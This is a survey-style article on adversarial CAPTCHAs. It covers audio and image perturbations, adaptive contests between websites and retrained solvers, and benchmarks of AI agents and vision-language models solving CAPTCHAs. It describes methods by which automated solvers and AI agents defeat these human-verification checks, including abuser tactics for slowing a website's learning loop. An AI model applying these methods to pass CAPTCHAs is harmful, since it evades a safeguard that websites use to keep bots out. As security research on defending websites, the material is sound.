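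People read 91.25% of 400 four-character CAPTCHAs correctly and took 8.5 seconds on average. This is a good result, though the study had no comparison group reading ordinary text.

### Sound: speech that a recogniser does not transcribe

Blind people cannot use text or picture CAPTCHAs and depend on spoken ones. *Attacks as Defenses* (Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier results in which programs solved audio CAPTCHAs up to 98.3% of the time, while people passed fewer than half. Websites had added background noise to stop the programs, but noise makes the words harder for both people and programs to recognize.

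Attacks on speech assistants exploit differences between human hearing and speech recognition. A website can use the same differences defensively, to produce speech that people understand but a recogniser does not. Abdullah and colleagues wanted the recogniser to return nothing at all, because even a wrong transcript can help an abuser. If the recogniser returns "too", the abuser can work out that the answer was "two". Even an unrelated word such as "crown" is useful if the recogniser returns it every time it hears "two".

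They reviewed 20 published attacks and tested three. Two computed a perturbation on one recogniser, but other recognisers tended to return words that sounded much more like the original. The third, called Kenansville, removes the weakest frequencies, which people hardly hear. It transferred well, but an adaptive opponent can undo it by adding a little random noise to fill the gaps left by the removed frequencies.

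Their own method, Yeehaw Junction, also lowers the strongest frequencies. Suppose four neighbouring frequencies have strengths of 2, 9, 5 and 1. The method sets everything below 3 to zero and lowers everything above 6 to 6, which leaves 0, 6, 5 and 0. It then adds random noise, and it searches for the mildest cut that makes a recogniser return no text. An abuser can fill the zeros with noise, but this does not restore the 9. People can still recognise the sound because they identify vowels largely by where the peaks lie, and the highest peak has not moved.

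How well the clips work on other recognisers depends heavily on which one they were designed against. Clips designed against Microsoft's Azure recogniser also produced empty transcripts in 93% of cases on Google's, 97% on IBM's and 81% on Wit.ai's, while clips designed against IBM's produced them in only 31% of cases on Azure. If a CAPTCHA has six spoken items, a solver that returns text for 19% of them, as Wit.ai's did with the Azure clips, would get through all six in about 0.005% of attempts, even if all its text were correct. Under the same assumption, a solver that returns text for 69%, as Azure did with the IBM clips, would succeed in about 11%. Azure was a good substitute because it was the hardest recogniser to get an empty transcript from, but the clips that achieved this also had the lowest sound quality.

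Abdullah and colleagues then trained a small recogniser on 72,800 altered recordings, assuming that the abuser knows exactly where each item begins. It recognised up to 51% of single items, which amounts to solving about 1.7% of six-item CAPTCHAs. They present this as a success compared with earlier solvers, but the rate is above the 1% at which they consider an audio CAPTCHA broken. Removing more of the weak frequencies would bring the rate below 0.5% but reduce sound quality.

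In the listening test, 201 people each transcribed one clip from Yeehaw Junction, one from Google's reCAPTCHA and one from a version of Kenansville strong enough to withstand added noise. Each clip contained three or four words. Listeners made an average of 1.21 word errors with Yeehaw Junction, 1.50 with reCAPTCHA and 3.09 with Kenansville. More than half left the Kenansville answer blank, but nobody left the Yeehaw Junction answer blank.

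Participants could evidently understand most of the words, but a CAPTCHA normally requires all of them, and the paper gives no pass rate. An average of about 1.2 errors could mean that everyone made one or two mistakes and failed, or that 70% of people made none and the rest got all four words wrong. The large standard deviation of 1.69 fits the second case better.

The phrases in the listening test were also shorter than the six-item CAPTCHAs in the security estimates. The retrained recogniser, which gets 51% of items right, would solve about 7% of four-item CAPTCHAs and 13% of three-item ones. Longer CAPTCHAs would be safer, but listeners would be more likely to fail them.

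### Pictures without an original

*Defensive Adversarial CAPTCHA* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) generates the picture from a description, so the abuser has no clean original to find. It uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step until a picture emerges.

A language model first expands a category such as "goldfish" into a sentence about a goldfish swimming in a bowl. In the early steps of generation, CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, steers the picture towards this sentence. At each later step, the method averages the label probabilities from three substitute classifiers and uses the gradient to push the unfinished picture towards misclassification. The perturbation thus becomes part of the goldfish and the bowl rather than a separate layer of noise on top.

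The paper's introduction gives an attack success rate of nearly 99.4% against an unknown model, which is the best of 20 results. Du and colleagues drew five sets of three substitute models from seven image classifiers and tested each set on the four classifiers left out. Success rates ranged from 95.4% to 99.4% and averaged just under 98%. The highest was against EfficientNet, with ResNet152, SeResNeXt101 and MobileNetV2 as substitutes. All seven models are ordinary classifiers that choose among the thousand ImageNet labels, and none is a vision-language model or a program built to solve CAPTCHAs.

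Each trial was one generated picture, and any label other than the intended one counted as a success. The DeepCAPTCHA tests used the same measure, which is lenient because a bot only has to choose among the few answers on offer. It would also count a failure of the generator as a success, because the classifier is right not to label a picture "goldfish" if it doesn't look like one. Du and colleagues found that one-word descriptions could lead to wrong or unrealistic pictures, so they use whole sentences. They judged quality by having CLIP score how well each picture fitted its description, but these scores don't measure how many people would pass the test.

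It is also doubtful that the target model was truly unknown to the generator. In the published algorithm, the generator checks the unfinished picture against the target model at every step and stops as soon as the model gives a wrong label. A website cannot do this because it has no access to the abuser's solver. If the experiments followed the algorithm as written, the generator reached 99.4% with feedback from its target, and a real website should expect a lower figure.

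Du and colleagues also tested four existing defences that clean or randomly alter the picture or otherwise make a classifier more robust. The attack still succeeded in 95.7% to 100% of trials. Retraining the classifier on adversarial pictures would be a more demanding test. Removing the clean original protects the website against an image search, but an abuser who knows the method could generate his own pictures from descriptions. Each would come with its correct label, so he would not have to pay anyone to label them.

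### Choosing a nearby wrong label

CAPTCHA designers don't need to generate new pictures if they can make the noise on a photograph faint enough. Litman and Hajaj find false labels that need little noise in two ways. One uses a map of the labels that a classifier often confuses across the whole collection of photographs. The other ranks the labels by the probability that the classifier gives them for a single photograph, then picks the label at a rank the designer chooses.

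They also retrained the classifiers repeatedly on altered pictures, and report that their noise held up notably better than the earlier kind and that the second way of choosing labels in particular remained effective. This is encouraging because an abuser would try retraining, but noise that fools a classifier may not stop a bot. A label that the classifier already ranks near the top is easy to reach because the picture needs little change. The true label may then remain in second or third place, and a bot that compares only the answers on offer would still choose it.

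### Illusions in place of computed noise

Other designs do not compute a perturbation. Litman and Hajaj describe IllusionCAPTCHA (2025) as using visual illusions that people can perceive but AI systems fail to solve. Xu and colleagues' definition of adversarial CAPTCHAs includes this design because it covers any technique that fools machine-learning models. An older definition they cite would exclude illusions because it requires the methods used to make adversarial examples.

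An illusion needs no gradient or substitute model, so the website does not have to guess which solver it faces. But once solvers can read the illusion, the website has to find another, whereas a website that uses computed noise can recalculate it on a newer network. Yeehaw Junction lies between the two approaches because it relies on a difference between human hearing and speech recognition, but the website can adjust the strength of the effect against a newer recogniser.

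The table lists the designs that use a perturbation. Their success rates are not directly comparable because some are for whole CAPTCHAs and others are for single characters, spoken items or pictures.

| Design | Medium | Perturbation | Solvers tested | Human pass rate | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aCAPTCHA | Handwritten digits | Altered frequencies | 3 neural networks, 2 older classifiers | 88.0% (four digits), 82.2% (six) | Retrained network read up to 48.61% of four-digit CAPTCHAs |
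| aCAPTCHA | Photographs | Strong pixel noise | 4 neural networks | 79.2% to 81.6% | Filters only |
| Robust Text CAPTCHAs | Letters and digits | Mixed characters and noise from a blurred gradient | 16 neural networks, 9 older classifiers, 2 commercial text readers | 91.25% (four characters) | Networks trained on labelled samples read up to 21.56% of single characters |
| Yeehaw Junction | Speech | Weak frequencies removed, strong ones lowered | 4 commercial recognisers | No pass rate; 1.21 word errors per phrase | Retrained recogniser got up to 51% of single items |
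| Defensive Adversarial CAPTCHA | Generated pictures | Part of the picture from the start | 7 image classifiers | Not among its measures | Four existing defences; attack succeeded in 95.7% to 100% of trials |
| Noise towards a nearby label | Photographs | Pixel noise scaled by the gradient | 6 image classifiers | Not tested | Repeated retraining; reported to hold up better than earlier noise |

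## What happens when solvers adapt

Abusers can train their solvers on the CAPTCHAs a website shows, and the website can learn about those solvers from the answers they submit. Most of the tests described so far covered only one or two rounds of this exchange. Researchers retrained a solver on altered pictures, then either counted how many it could read or, as with DeepCAPTCHA, computed new noise and found that it fooled the retrained networks.

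Two studies tested repeated changes to the noise and got opposite results. In one, a real website kept adjusting its noise to the bots that visited it, and the bots' success rate dropped at each stage. In the other, a simulated solver recovered from new noise twelve times in a row.

### Testing against an opponent who knows

A defence can look strong simply because nobody has seriously tried to beat it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on defences for image classifiers, therefore recommends testing them with adaptive attacks. An attacker builds an adaptive attack after the designers have fully specified the defence, using everything known about it. If the designers then change the defence, the attacker gets to study the new version too.

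Existing attacks are not enough to test a new defence, because they target older ones. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the example of gradient masking, where a defence spoils the gradient that an attack follows. The attack stops finding perturbations, but they still exist, and an attacker may find them another way. A defence must withstand attacks that were not adapted to it, but this proves very little.

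Even researchers who try to test their defences against adaptive attacks tend to stop too early. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen published defences whose designers had attempted such tests, and got around them all. No single strategy would have worked on every defence, and they conclude that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

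Adversarial noise in a CAPTCHA counts as a defence only if it still stops an abuser who knows how the website generates it. A solver retrained to read through the noise is also a defence, in the original sense of protecting a classifier from adversarial examples. Showing that the solver has recovered its accuracy therefore requires testing it on new noise, computed by a website operator who knows about the retraining.

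*Obfuscated Gradients* recommends running several attacks and counting the best result for each image. For CAPTCHAs, this gives an upper limit on a bot's pass rate, because a bot usually gets to submit only one answer per picture. Suppose two solvers each read 10% of a website's CAPTCHAs and never the same ones. The combined count is 20%, but a bot that can't tell which solver is right will still pass only 10% of the time.

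### A website that learns from wrong answers

Shi, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Text Captcha Is Dead*, describe advCAPTCHA, a system for adding adversarial noise to text CAPTCHAs, which ran for nine months on a large international online platform with nearly a billion users. It works in a loop:

1. Train a substitute model to read the website's CAPTCHAs.
2. Use the substitute to compute perturbations for new CAPTCHAs.
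3. Show these to visitors whom the website suspects of being bots.
4. Use their wrong answers to make the substitute more like the bots' solvers, and return to the second step.

A wrong answer is useful because the website knows the right one. Suppose a picture reads "K7MP", and the noise makes the substitute read the K as an X. If a bot answers "R7MP", the noise has worked, but the bot's solver evidently differs from the substitute. The website can then train the substitute to answer "R7MP" too. Written generally, with aᵢ for the bots' answers to the perturbed pictures x′ᵢ, the refinement looks for parameters θ of the substitute g that

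minimise Σᵢ loss( g_θ(x′ᵢ), aᵢ )

The website trains its model on aᵢ instead of the true text, which ordinary training would use, because perturbations computed on a model that makes the solver's mistakes are more likely to transfer. Papernot and colleagues trained substitutes for commercial services in much the same way, but they had to send queries to those services. A website already receives the solver's answers, because a bot must answer the CAPTCHA to pass.

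Attackers whom the website had identified passed 76% of ordinary CAPTCHAs. The first perturbed version cut this to 36%, broader training data for the substitute cut it to 17%, and refinement cut it to 12%. A bot then needed an average of 8.3 attempts per pass instead of 1.3, which is a large effect for a system in real use. But 12% is still more than twice the highest limit researchers have proposed for the false acceptance rate, and a bot with three tries would get through about 32% of the time.

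People passed 85.5% of the perturbed CAPTCHAs and 89.8% of the ordinary ones, so their failure rate was about two fifths higher on the perturbed ones (14.5% compared with 10.2%). The website shows perturbed CAPTCHAs only to suspected bots, so the extra failures affect only people it wrongly suspects.

Shao and colleagues criticise the system because solvers still recognised more than 30% of its CAPTCHAs and because it relies on queries to the solver. The first objection applies to the early version, but the later recognition rates were 17% and 12%. The second objection is more serious because the website must decide that a visitor is a bot before it can learn from the bot's answers, and the CAPTCHA is supposed to determine whether the visitor is a bot.

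The same difficulty affects the success rates, since Shi and colleagues measured security only on attackers they had identified with high confidence. The strict standard makes sense because people mistaken for attackers would inflate the measured rate. If one in ten supposed attackers were a person, and people pass 85.5% of the time, those people alone would add 8.6 percentage points, most of the final 12%. But the sample leaves out bots that behave enough like people to escape notice. Their owners have probably put more effort into them, and perhaps into their solvers too. The rate for all bots could therefore be higher than the 12% measured for recognisable ones.

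The live figures also include whatever the bots' owners did in response during those months, which may have been nothing. Shi and colleagues tested a response offline. Their solver read 7% of the perturbed CAPTCHAs at first and 43% after retraining. The website's side then refined its substitute, and the rate fell to 13%. (This sits badly with the statement by Shao and colleagues that nobody before them had considered an abuser who trains on labelled CAPTCHAs from a deployed system.)

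The solver's reported success rate could be 7%, 43% or 13%, depending on when the test stops. The test ended after the website's refinement, and nothing suggests that the solver could not have retrained again. That refinement did not bring the rate back down to 7%, but one exchange is too little to tell whether the solver would end each round with a higher rate.

An abuser who knows about the loop has an easier option than retraining his solver. When the solver is unsure of a picture, he can submit a random answer. The attempt would probably have failed anyway, and the website then trains its substitute on that random answer. He could also request a new picture whenever the solver's confidence is low, so that the website collects few of the solver's real mistakes. Either trick would slow the refinement, but it would also make the bot look more suspicious, because people rarely type random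 letters or reject one picture after another.

### A solver with a second model

*CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) describes a program for solving reCAPTCHA v2 picture puzzles. The program takes screenshots, finds the puzzle and labels each square with one of two models. The first is a small YOLO model, trained on 13 kinds of object and published by other researchers, which labels a square in about 4 milliseconds. If its confidence is below 70%, or the target object is not one of the 13 kinds, the program uses an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, which takes 225 milliseconds.

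On 893 unaltered test pictures of 16 kinds of object, the YOLO model was right 75.5% of the time, the vision-language model 80.5%, and the two together 85.4%. The combination used the slower vision-language model for only 30% of the pictures.

Salman and Bicakci then tested a defense that a website could use. They computed noise against the published YOLO model with ten steps of projected gradient descent, changing no pixel value by more than 4/255. The model's accuracy on the types of object it could recognize fell from 83.1% to zero. On the same images, the vision-language model's accuracy fell from 78.7% to 75.0%. The noise was computed from the YOLO model's gradient, and little of its effect transferred to the vision-language model, which has a very different design.

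The solver could therefore get labels for the pictures its fast model had failed on. Salman and Bicakci used the vision-language model to label clean and perturbed copies of training pictures, retrained the YOLO model on them, and compared the result with that of retraining on the true labels.

| Perturbed training pictures | Perturbed test pictures read, model's labels | Perturbed test pictures read, true labels | Clean test pictures read, model's labels | Clean test pictures read, true labels |
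|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| 442 | 27.8% | 32.6% | 72.1% | 80.4% |
| 897 | 47.8% | 57.4% | 74.0% | 80.4% |
| 1,794 | 57.0% | 66.8% | 72.5% | 80.1% |
| 4,498 | 62.5% | 69.7% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| 10,790 | 65.0% | 71.0% | 73.1% | 77.7% |

Labels that were wrong about 30% of the time were good enough to train the student. If the teacher labels 70 of 100 buses correctly and spreads the other 30 across a dozen wrong labels, "bus" is still by far the most common label for pictures of buses, so the student learns it.

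Most of the recovery came from the first 1,800 or so pictures, which Salman and Bicakci equate with about 200 puzzles. The median puzzle in their live test took 17.1 seconds, so one computer could collect 200 in about an hour. Adapting also permanently lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures, by about 10 percentage points with the model's labels and 5 with the true ones. A website could exploit this by mixing clean and perturbed pictures.

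The retrained YOLO model was still worse at recognizing perturbed pictures than its teacher, the vision-language model, at 65% against 75%. An abuser could skip the retraining and give every square to the teacher. This would take about two seconds for a nine-square puzzle, which hardly matters when the whole puzzle takes 17. The fall from 83% to zero was less damaging than it sounds, because the noise disabled only the part of the solver that saves time and computing costs. The abuser still had a slower part that recognizes ordinary pictures nearly as well.

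The website can also change the question instead of the picture, by asking for objects that the YOLO model has never learned. Salman and Bicakci tried this with three new kinds of object, again using the vision-language model's labels. After training on five pictures, about as many as one puzzle supplies, the YOLO model recognised 86% of taxis, 74% of tractors and 48% of boats. With ten pictures it recognised 96% of taxis. Taxis are nearly all yellow cars on a street, whereas a rowing boat looks little like a yacht. Learning boats also lowered accuracy on the old objects by 17 points, against about 7 for taxis and tractors. These figures are rough, because they are averages over ten runs, each tested on only five pictures. But a new object seems to delay a solver of this kind for a few puzzles at most, and the vision-language model could recognise all the boats and tractors from the start.

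### Twelve rounds of new noise

The test that showed a recovery to 65% was not adaptive, because its pictures carried noise computed against the YOLO model before it was retrained. Salman and Bicakci therefore ran a longer contest of twelve rounds, which they describe as monthly. In each round, the website trains a substitute model, uses it to compute new noise, and adds the noise to the pictures. The solver then labels the perturbed pictures and retrains.

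In this simulation, the website's operators have the published YOLO model, the training data and the training procedure, and they know that the solver retrains on perturbed pictures. They lack only the labels that the vision-language model assigns and the order in which the solver shuffles its training pictures. To test how much these two unknowns matter, Salman and Bicakci compared four solvers. Two learned from the true labels and two from the vision-language model's labels, and in each pair one used the same shuffling order as the website's substitute.

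| Source of labels | Shuffling order | Accuracy under new noise, before retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | Same as the substitute's | 28.4% | 60.1% |
| True labels | Different | 52.9% | 64.2% |
| Vision-language model | Same as the substitute's | 58.2% | 62.3% |
| Vision-language model | Different | 58.9% | 62.3% |

These figures are averages over the twelve rounds. In some months, new noise cut accuracy on the perturbed pictures almost to zero until the solver retrained, but on average every solver recovered to between 60% and 64%.

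The figures before retraining depend on how closely the substitute matches the solver. A solver trained on the same labels in the same order is nearly a copy of the substitute, so noise computed on one works on the other. A solver trained on the pictures in a different order ends up less like the substitute. In the last round, a measure of how closely the gradients of solver and substitute agreed was 0.42 for the near-copy, 0.07 for the solver with its own order, and 0.02 for the solver that shared the order but had the vision-language model's labels.

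The teacher's mistakes made the solver harder to imitate, and Salman and Bicakci conclude that a cheap, imperfect teacher protects a solver as well as a perfect one. The broader finding that solvers can recover with imperfect labels is well supported. It is less certain that noisy labels work better than true ones (58.9% against 52.9%), because the table gives only one average per solver and doesn't show how much that average would vary if the year were repeated.

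The vision-language model could also help before any retraining, provided the program called it at the right times. Retraining on perturbed pictures tended to make the YOLO model overconfident. Its confidence was exactly 1 in 28% of cases and rarely fell below the 70% threshold, so only 4% of perturbed squares went to the vision-language model. Salman and Bicakci prevented this with label smoothing, which trains a model towards a probability of about 0.9 for the right label instead of 1. The program then passed on 29% to 46% of the perturbed squares, and one solver's accuracy under new noise rose from 58.2% to 70.2%.

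An adaptive website could exploit this threshold with DeepCAPTCHA's noise, which has to make the network at least 80% confident in a false label. That confidence would be enough to keep the picture from reaching the second model. The abuser could respond by sending every square to the second model, which would add two seconds.

The monthly schedule favours the solver. No step in the simulation takes a month, and if collecting the pictures takes about an hour, even the near-copy might be back at 60% within a day. Its average over a 30-day month would then be 59%, from one day at 28.4% and 29 days at 60.1%. A website that recomputed its noise every hour would do far better against this solver, though not against the vision-language model.

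The website also left other options unused. It limited its noise to 4/255, although people can recognise a bus under much stronger noise. It computed the noise on a single substitute model, although noise computed on several models at once usually transfers better, and it could easily have trained a dozen substitutes with different shuffling orders. Salman and Bicakci write that none of their findings gives the website a way to respond, but stronger noise and multiple substitutes are obvious things to try.

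All the accuracy figures in this contest are for single squares, with the model choosing among all the object types, so they can't be compared directly with the pass rates from advCAPTCHA. If a puzzle required the right label for all nine squares, an accuracy of 85.4% per square would mean passing only 24% of puzzles. In the live test on Google's demonstration page, the solver got 87.9% of 206 puzzles right at the first attempt, and all 100 sessions ended in a pass. Real puzzles are easier than the single-square test because confusing a car with a bus doesn't matter when the question is about bicycles. The live puzzles had none of the computed noise, so the solver's pass rate on perturbed puzzles remains unmeasured.

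### If the noise also targets the second model

In all these experiments, the website computed its noise only against YOLO models. Its operators were assumed not to know that the solver also contained a vision-language model. Much of the result depends on this assumption, because the vision-language model both reads the squares that the YOLO model misses and supplies the labels that the YOLO model needs to recover.

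A real website could quickly test whether a suspected bot relies on the published YOLO model by showing it a batch of puzzles on which that model always fails. If the bot still clicks the right squares, another model or a person must be solving them. Salman and Bicakci assume the website has no access to the vision-language model's predictions, but in practice the website receives every click.

The website could then look for one perturbation r that misleads both models:

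maximise over r: loss_YOLO(x + r, y) + λ · loss_VLM(x + r, y), with no value of r larger than ε

Here y is the true label, and the weight λ sets how much the vision-language model counts. Liu and colleagues similarly designed a car's camouflage against both a detector and a depth model, and adding the depth model weakened the effect on the detector only slightly. The vision-language model in this solver is open, so a website that guessed which model it was could compute the gradient directly.

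*Adversarial Confusion Attack* (2025) proposes noise of this kind as an adversarial CAPTCHA against AI agents. It does not aim at any particular wrong answer. It maximises the entropy of the model's next token:

H = −Σₜ p(t | x + r) · log p(t | x + r)

where p(t | x + r) is the probability the model gives to token t after seeing the perturbed picture. Entropy is low when the model is sure and high when many continuations seem equally likely. Suppose a model has to choose among 16 labels. If it gives one of them 90% and splits the rest evenly, H is about 0.6. If it gives each the same probability, H is 2.77, and a guess is right one time in sixteen. The paper also includes screenshots in which the noise transfers to proprietary models.

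The harm to the solver's retraining would depend on which mistakes the teacher makes. Suppose the noise leaves the teacher with correct labels for 40 out of 100 buses. If the other 60 are split evenly among twelve wrong labels, "bus" is still the most common label, and the YOLO model can probably learn something from it. If all 60 are labeled "bridge", the YOLO model learns to classify perturbed buses as bridges. A website that wants to ruin the labels should therefore either push all pictures of one kind towards the same false label or cause so many errors that the correct label is no longer clearly the most common.

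The abuser can respond by switching to a different teacher, either another open model or a commercial one, or by keeping only the labels on which several models agree. Noise transfers to commercial models, but unreliably, and the website would have to mislead every model the abuser might try. He can also pay people to label a few hundred puzzles, and their labels are immune to the noise by definition. The column for true labels in the first of Salman and Bicakci's experiments shows roughly what results he could expect. Noise against the second model would make recovery slower and more expensive, but could not prevent it.

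### Why the two contests ended differently

When a bot fails a CAPTCHA, usually only the website knows the right answer. advCAPTCHA uses each mistake to improve its substitute model, while the bot's owners learn only that the answer was wrong.

When a solver passes a CAPTCHA, the website confirms that its answer was correct, which gives the abuser a labelled example. At a success rate of 12%, 10,000 attempts produce 1,200 correctly labelled CAPTCHAs. The solver could already read these, so they teach it less than its failures would. Even so, abusers can train a solver without labelling CAPTCHAs by hand. In *Semi-supervised deep learning approach to break common CAPTCHAs*, Bostik, Horak and colleagues demonstrated a text solver that trains automatically using a botnet, the kind of computer network that carries out denial-of-service attacks.

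Salman and Bicakci's solver gets around the problem differently, with a second model that labels the failures as well as the successes, about 70% of them correctly, without any help from the website. In their simulation, the solver learned from the website's pictures, but the website relied on a guess about the solver based on public information. It never used its own advantage, which was that it could see what the solver clicked. In the advCAPTCHA study, the website did watch the bots, but as far as anyone knows, the bots mostly did not adapt.

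If the solvers in the first study had included a vision-language model that the noise didn't fool, the bots' answers would have stayed mostly right, and the website would have had few wrong answers to learn from. The website could still have switched to a vision-language model as its substitute. Nobody has yet tested a website that refines its noise from the bot's clicks against a solver that labels its own failures.

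CAPTCHA designers could keep responding as solvers adapt, which is not possible with every use of protective noise. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit and Hong, 2021) examines tools that let people perturb their photographs before posting them, so that face-recognition systems trained on the pictures will later fail to recognise those people. One of these tools, Fawkes, had over 500,000 downloads. A company that has collected the photographs can wait for a better model, and the owners can no longer change the noise in them. A CAPTCHA image only has to resist solvers for the minute or so in which its answer is useful, and the website can replace the noise the next day.

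A website cannot keep countering retrained solvers indefinitely without making its CAPTCHAs harder for visitors. Litman and Hajaj point out that more robust classifiers take stronger noise to fool. Each round of retraining takes the solver's owner computing time, but the website's response can also cause more people to fail the test. The perturbed pictures in advCAPTCHA had already raised the number of people who failed by two fifths.

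## How well AI agents solve CAPTCHAs

Instead of training a solver, an attacker can give the puzzle to an AI agent, a program that uses a general vision-language model to interpret the web page and choose what to click, drag or type. These agents pass some CAPTCHAs nearly every time and others almost never, so an overall success rate depends heavily on which puzzles the researchers chose.

### What a benchmark has to fix

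GPT-5's scores on two kinds of CAPTCHA differed widely between two papers, although the puzzles had the same descriptions. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on adding up the numbers on dice, where it solved none of the puzzles, and on clicking icons in a given order, where it solved 10%. In *CaptchaMind* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), it solved 42% of the dice puzzles and 67% of the icon puzzles. One picture from the first set has six panels of dice with a total of 69, while an example from the second has eight dice with a total of 25. A benchmark therefore has to use a fixed set of puzzles, because the name of a task is a poor guide to its difficulty.

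Any comparison of agents also has to account for where the test takes place. In an offline test, the model receives a stored picture and returns its answer as text. In a simulator or on a live website, the agent also has to operate the page. In 2025, Teoh, Lin and colleagues presented an earlier agent, Halligan, which they had tested both ways. *COGNITION* reports that it solved 60.7% of 2,600 challenges in a closed test and 70.6% of 3,000 on live sites.

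An agent's success also depends on its framework, the software that passes screenshots to the model and carries out its actions. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 on the same 135 puzzles in three frameworks. It solved none in CrewAI, 1.48% in Browser-Use and 4.44% in Claude Cowork. The models with the most reasoning took 16 to 77 minutes on a single complex puzzle, so a test without a time limit can count answers that would arrive long after a real CAPTCHA had expired.

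A benchmark needs a human baseline, the share of people who pass the same test. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* reports a baseline of 98.8%, but those participants had a background in computer science. Eight people without that background solved 85.2% of the CAPTCHAs, and the oldest, who was over 80, solved 66.7%. Eight people are too few for a precise estimate, but a website's visitors are probably more like the second group than the first.

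Published human baselines vary in the same way. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists human pass rates from 87.0% to 99.8% for five earlier designs. *COGNITION* includes no human trial and relies on older measurements of commercial services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, where accuracy was roughly 80% to 90%. An agent that passes 80% of puzzles may therefore be close to human performance on one design and far below it on another.

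### Three tries

Websites usually allow more than one attempt. As with the false traffic signs, a solver that passes each attempt independently with probability p fails all three with probability (1 − p)³, so its chance of passing at least once is

P(success within three tries) = 1 − (1 − p)³

A solver that passes 40% of first attempts would get through within three tries 78% of the time, and one that passes 60% would get through 94% of the time.

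The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. This assumption can fail if a website keeps showing the same type of puzzle. Suppose an agent always solves one type, solves another 20% of the time, and meets each equally often. Its average success rate is 60%. But if the website chooses a type once and keeps showing it, the agent gets through within three tries (100% + 48.8%) / 2 = 74.4% of the time. The formula is right for each type separately but gives too high a figure when applied to the average.

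Memory can instead raise the pass rate above the formula's prediction, since an agent may learn from a failed attempt. *COGNITION* tested this with GPT-5 on nine difficult puzzle types. The model could see its earlier answers but was told only that they were wrong. It passed within three tries in 24.4% of cases on average, compared with the 21.0% the formula predicted from its single attempts.

Predicted and observed success rates differed more for individual puzzle types than on average. On puzzles that require turning an object to match a reference, the formula predicted a success rate of 0% and the model achieved 40%. On puzzles that require choosing parts of a picture, the formula predicted 65.7% and the model achieved 40%. But each observed rate comes from only five sessions, so one more success would have raised it by 20 percentage points. The formula's prediction of 0% for dice puzzles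 is also uncertain, because the collection contained only 11 of them. A model with a true success rate of 20% would fail all 11 about 9% of the time.

### What agents solve cheaply

The main test in *COGNITION* covered 378 puzzles of 18 types, some from real services and some synthetic. It compared six models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1 (with and without extended reasoning), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL. The models worked offline and had one attempt at each puzzle.

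AI agents solved 42.3% of the CAPTCHAs on average with the original instructions and 43.4% with instructions written to help them. GPT-5 did best, at 60.7%. Average success rates were above 40% on eleven types of CAPTCHA, including finding an animal in a grid and choosing a path to a marked destination. They stayed below 20% on six types: adding up dice, placing a dot at the end of a road, clicking icons in order, finding the largest area, rotating an object and choosing the parts of a picture that contain an object.

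The researchers called a CAPTCHA type broken if models solved more than 40% of its puzzles on average. That threshold is lenient toward the website, since even GPT-5's 10% solve rate on the icon puzzles is about twice the highest proposed limit for the false acceptance rate. The division into broken and unbroken types does show which puzzles cost an abuser more money to solve.

For the easy types, GPT-5 took tens of seconds per attempt, and each success cost less than 10 cents, including failed attempts. The six hard types cost ten to a hundred times as much. Human solving services charge about 0.5 to 2 cents per puzzle, so a general model was not necessarily cheaper, even where it worked well.

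Later models improved on the easy types. In tests for *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle that asked for an animal. They also solved 80% to 90% of the "Bingo" puzzles, in which the solver swaps two symbols to complete a line. Once the agent has read the grid correctly, it has only a few swaps to try and can check each one against the rule before it clicks.

### A small model trained for the task

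General models may do badly on a puzzle only because they haven't been trained on it. *CaptchaMind* generated 16,000 training puzzles of eight types and used them to train an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. The program that drew the puzzles also recorded the position of every relevant object, so nobody had to label them by hand.

They first trained the model on worked examples, which brought it to 68.1% on new puzzles. Then they let it practise and rewarded it for correct answers and useful intermediate steps. For the two types it still found hardest, they also rewarded it for drawing boxes around the relevant objects before answering. A box counted as correct if

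area shared by the drawn and true boxes / total area that the two boxes cover > 0.8

If the true box is 100 by 100 pixels, a drawn box of the same size placed 10 pixels too far to the right scores 9,000 / 11,000, or 0.82, and passes. A box 12 pixels too far scores 0.79 and fails. The model therefore had to locate objects precisely, which general models often fail to do.

The finished model solved 82.9% of the test puzzles. Without the reward for boxes, it solved 78.9%, and nearly all the loss came from the two puzzle types for which the researchers had used that reward. On the same test, a version of Halligan that the researchers had adapted to their simulator solved 54.7%, Claude 4 Sonnet 47.4%, Gemini 3 Pro 45.8% and GPT-5 33.6%. The comparison favours the trained model because it practised on puzzles from the same generator as the test. The test's format may also have affected some scores.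 Gemini 3 Pro got 0% on clicking icons in order and 3% on a sliding puzzle, possibly because of how it reports coordinates.

The trained solver also correctly answered 71.0% of 100 screenshots from live websites. With so few screenshots, the true rate is plausibly between about 62% and 80%. The researchers checked the solver's answers against their own hand-written ones instead of submitting them to the websites, so the test covered the visual puzzles but not checks on behaviour. The result still shows that a fairly small model can solve real puzzles without paid access to a commercial model.

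### Puzzles designed to stop agents

*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* presents puzzles meant to help websites block AI agents. The 27 types include counting holes in shapes, completing an animated jigsaw and reading text that appears only through motion. The researchers tested most models on all 519 puzzles but used a smaller set of 135 for the two most expensive models. The table gives the results for four of the six models. The numbers of solved puzzles were calculated from the published rates for each type, and the average gives every type equal weight.

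| Model | Puzzles | Solved | Average success rate | Total cost | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning | 135 | 8 | 5.9% | $3,122 | $390 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 135 | 4 | 3.0% | $224 | $56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 519 | 14 | 3.2% | $6.50 | $0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 519 | 6 | 1.3% | $50 | $8.35 |

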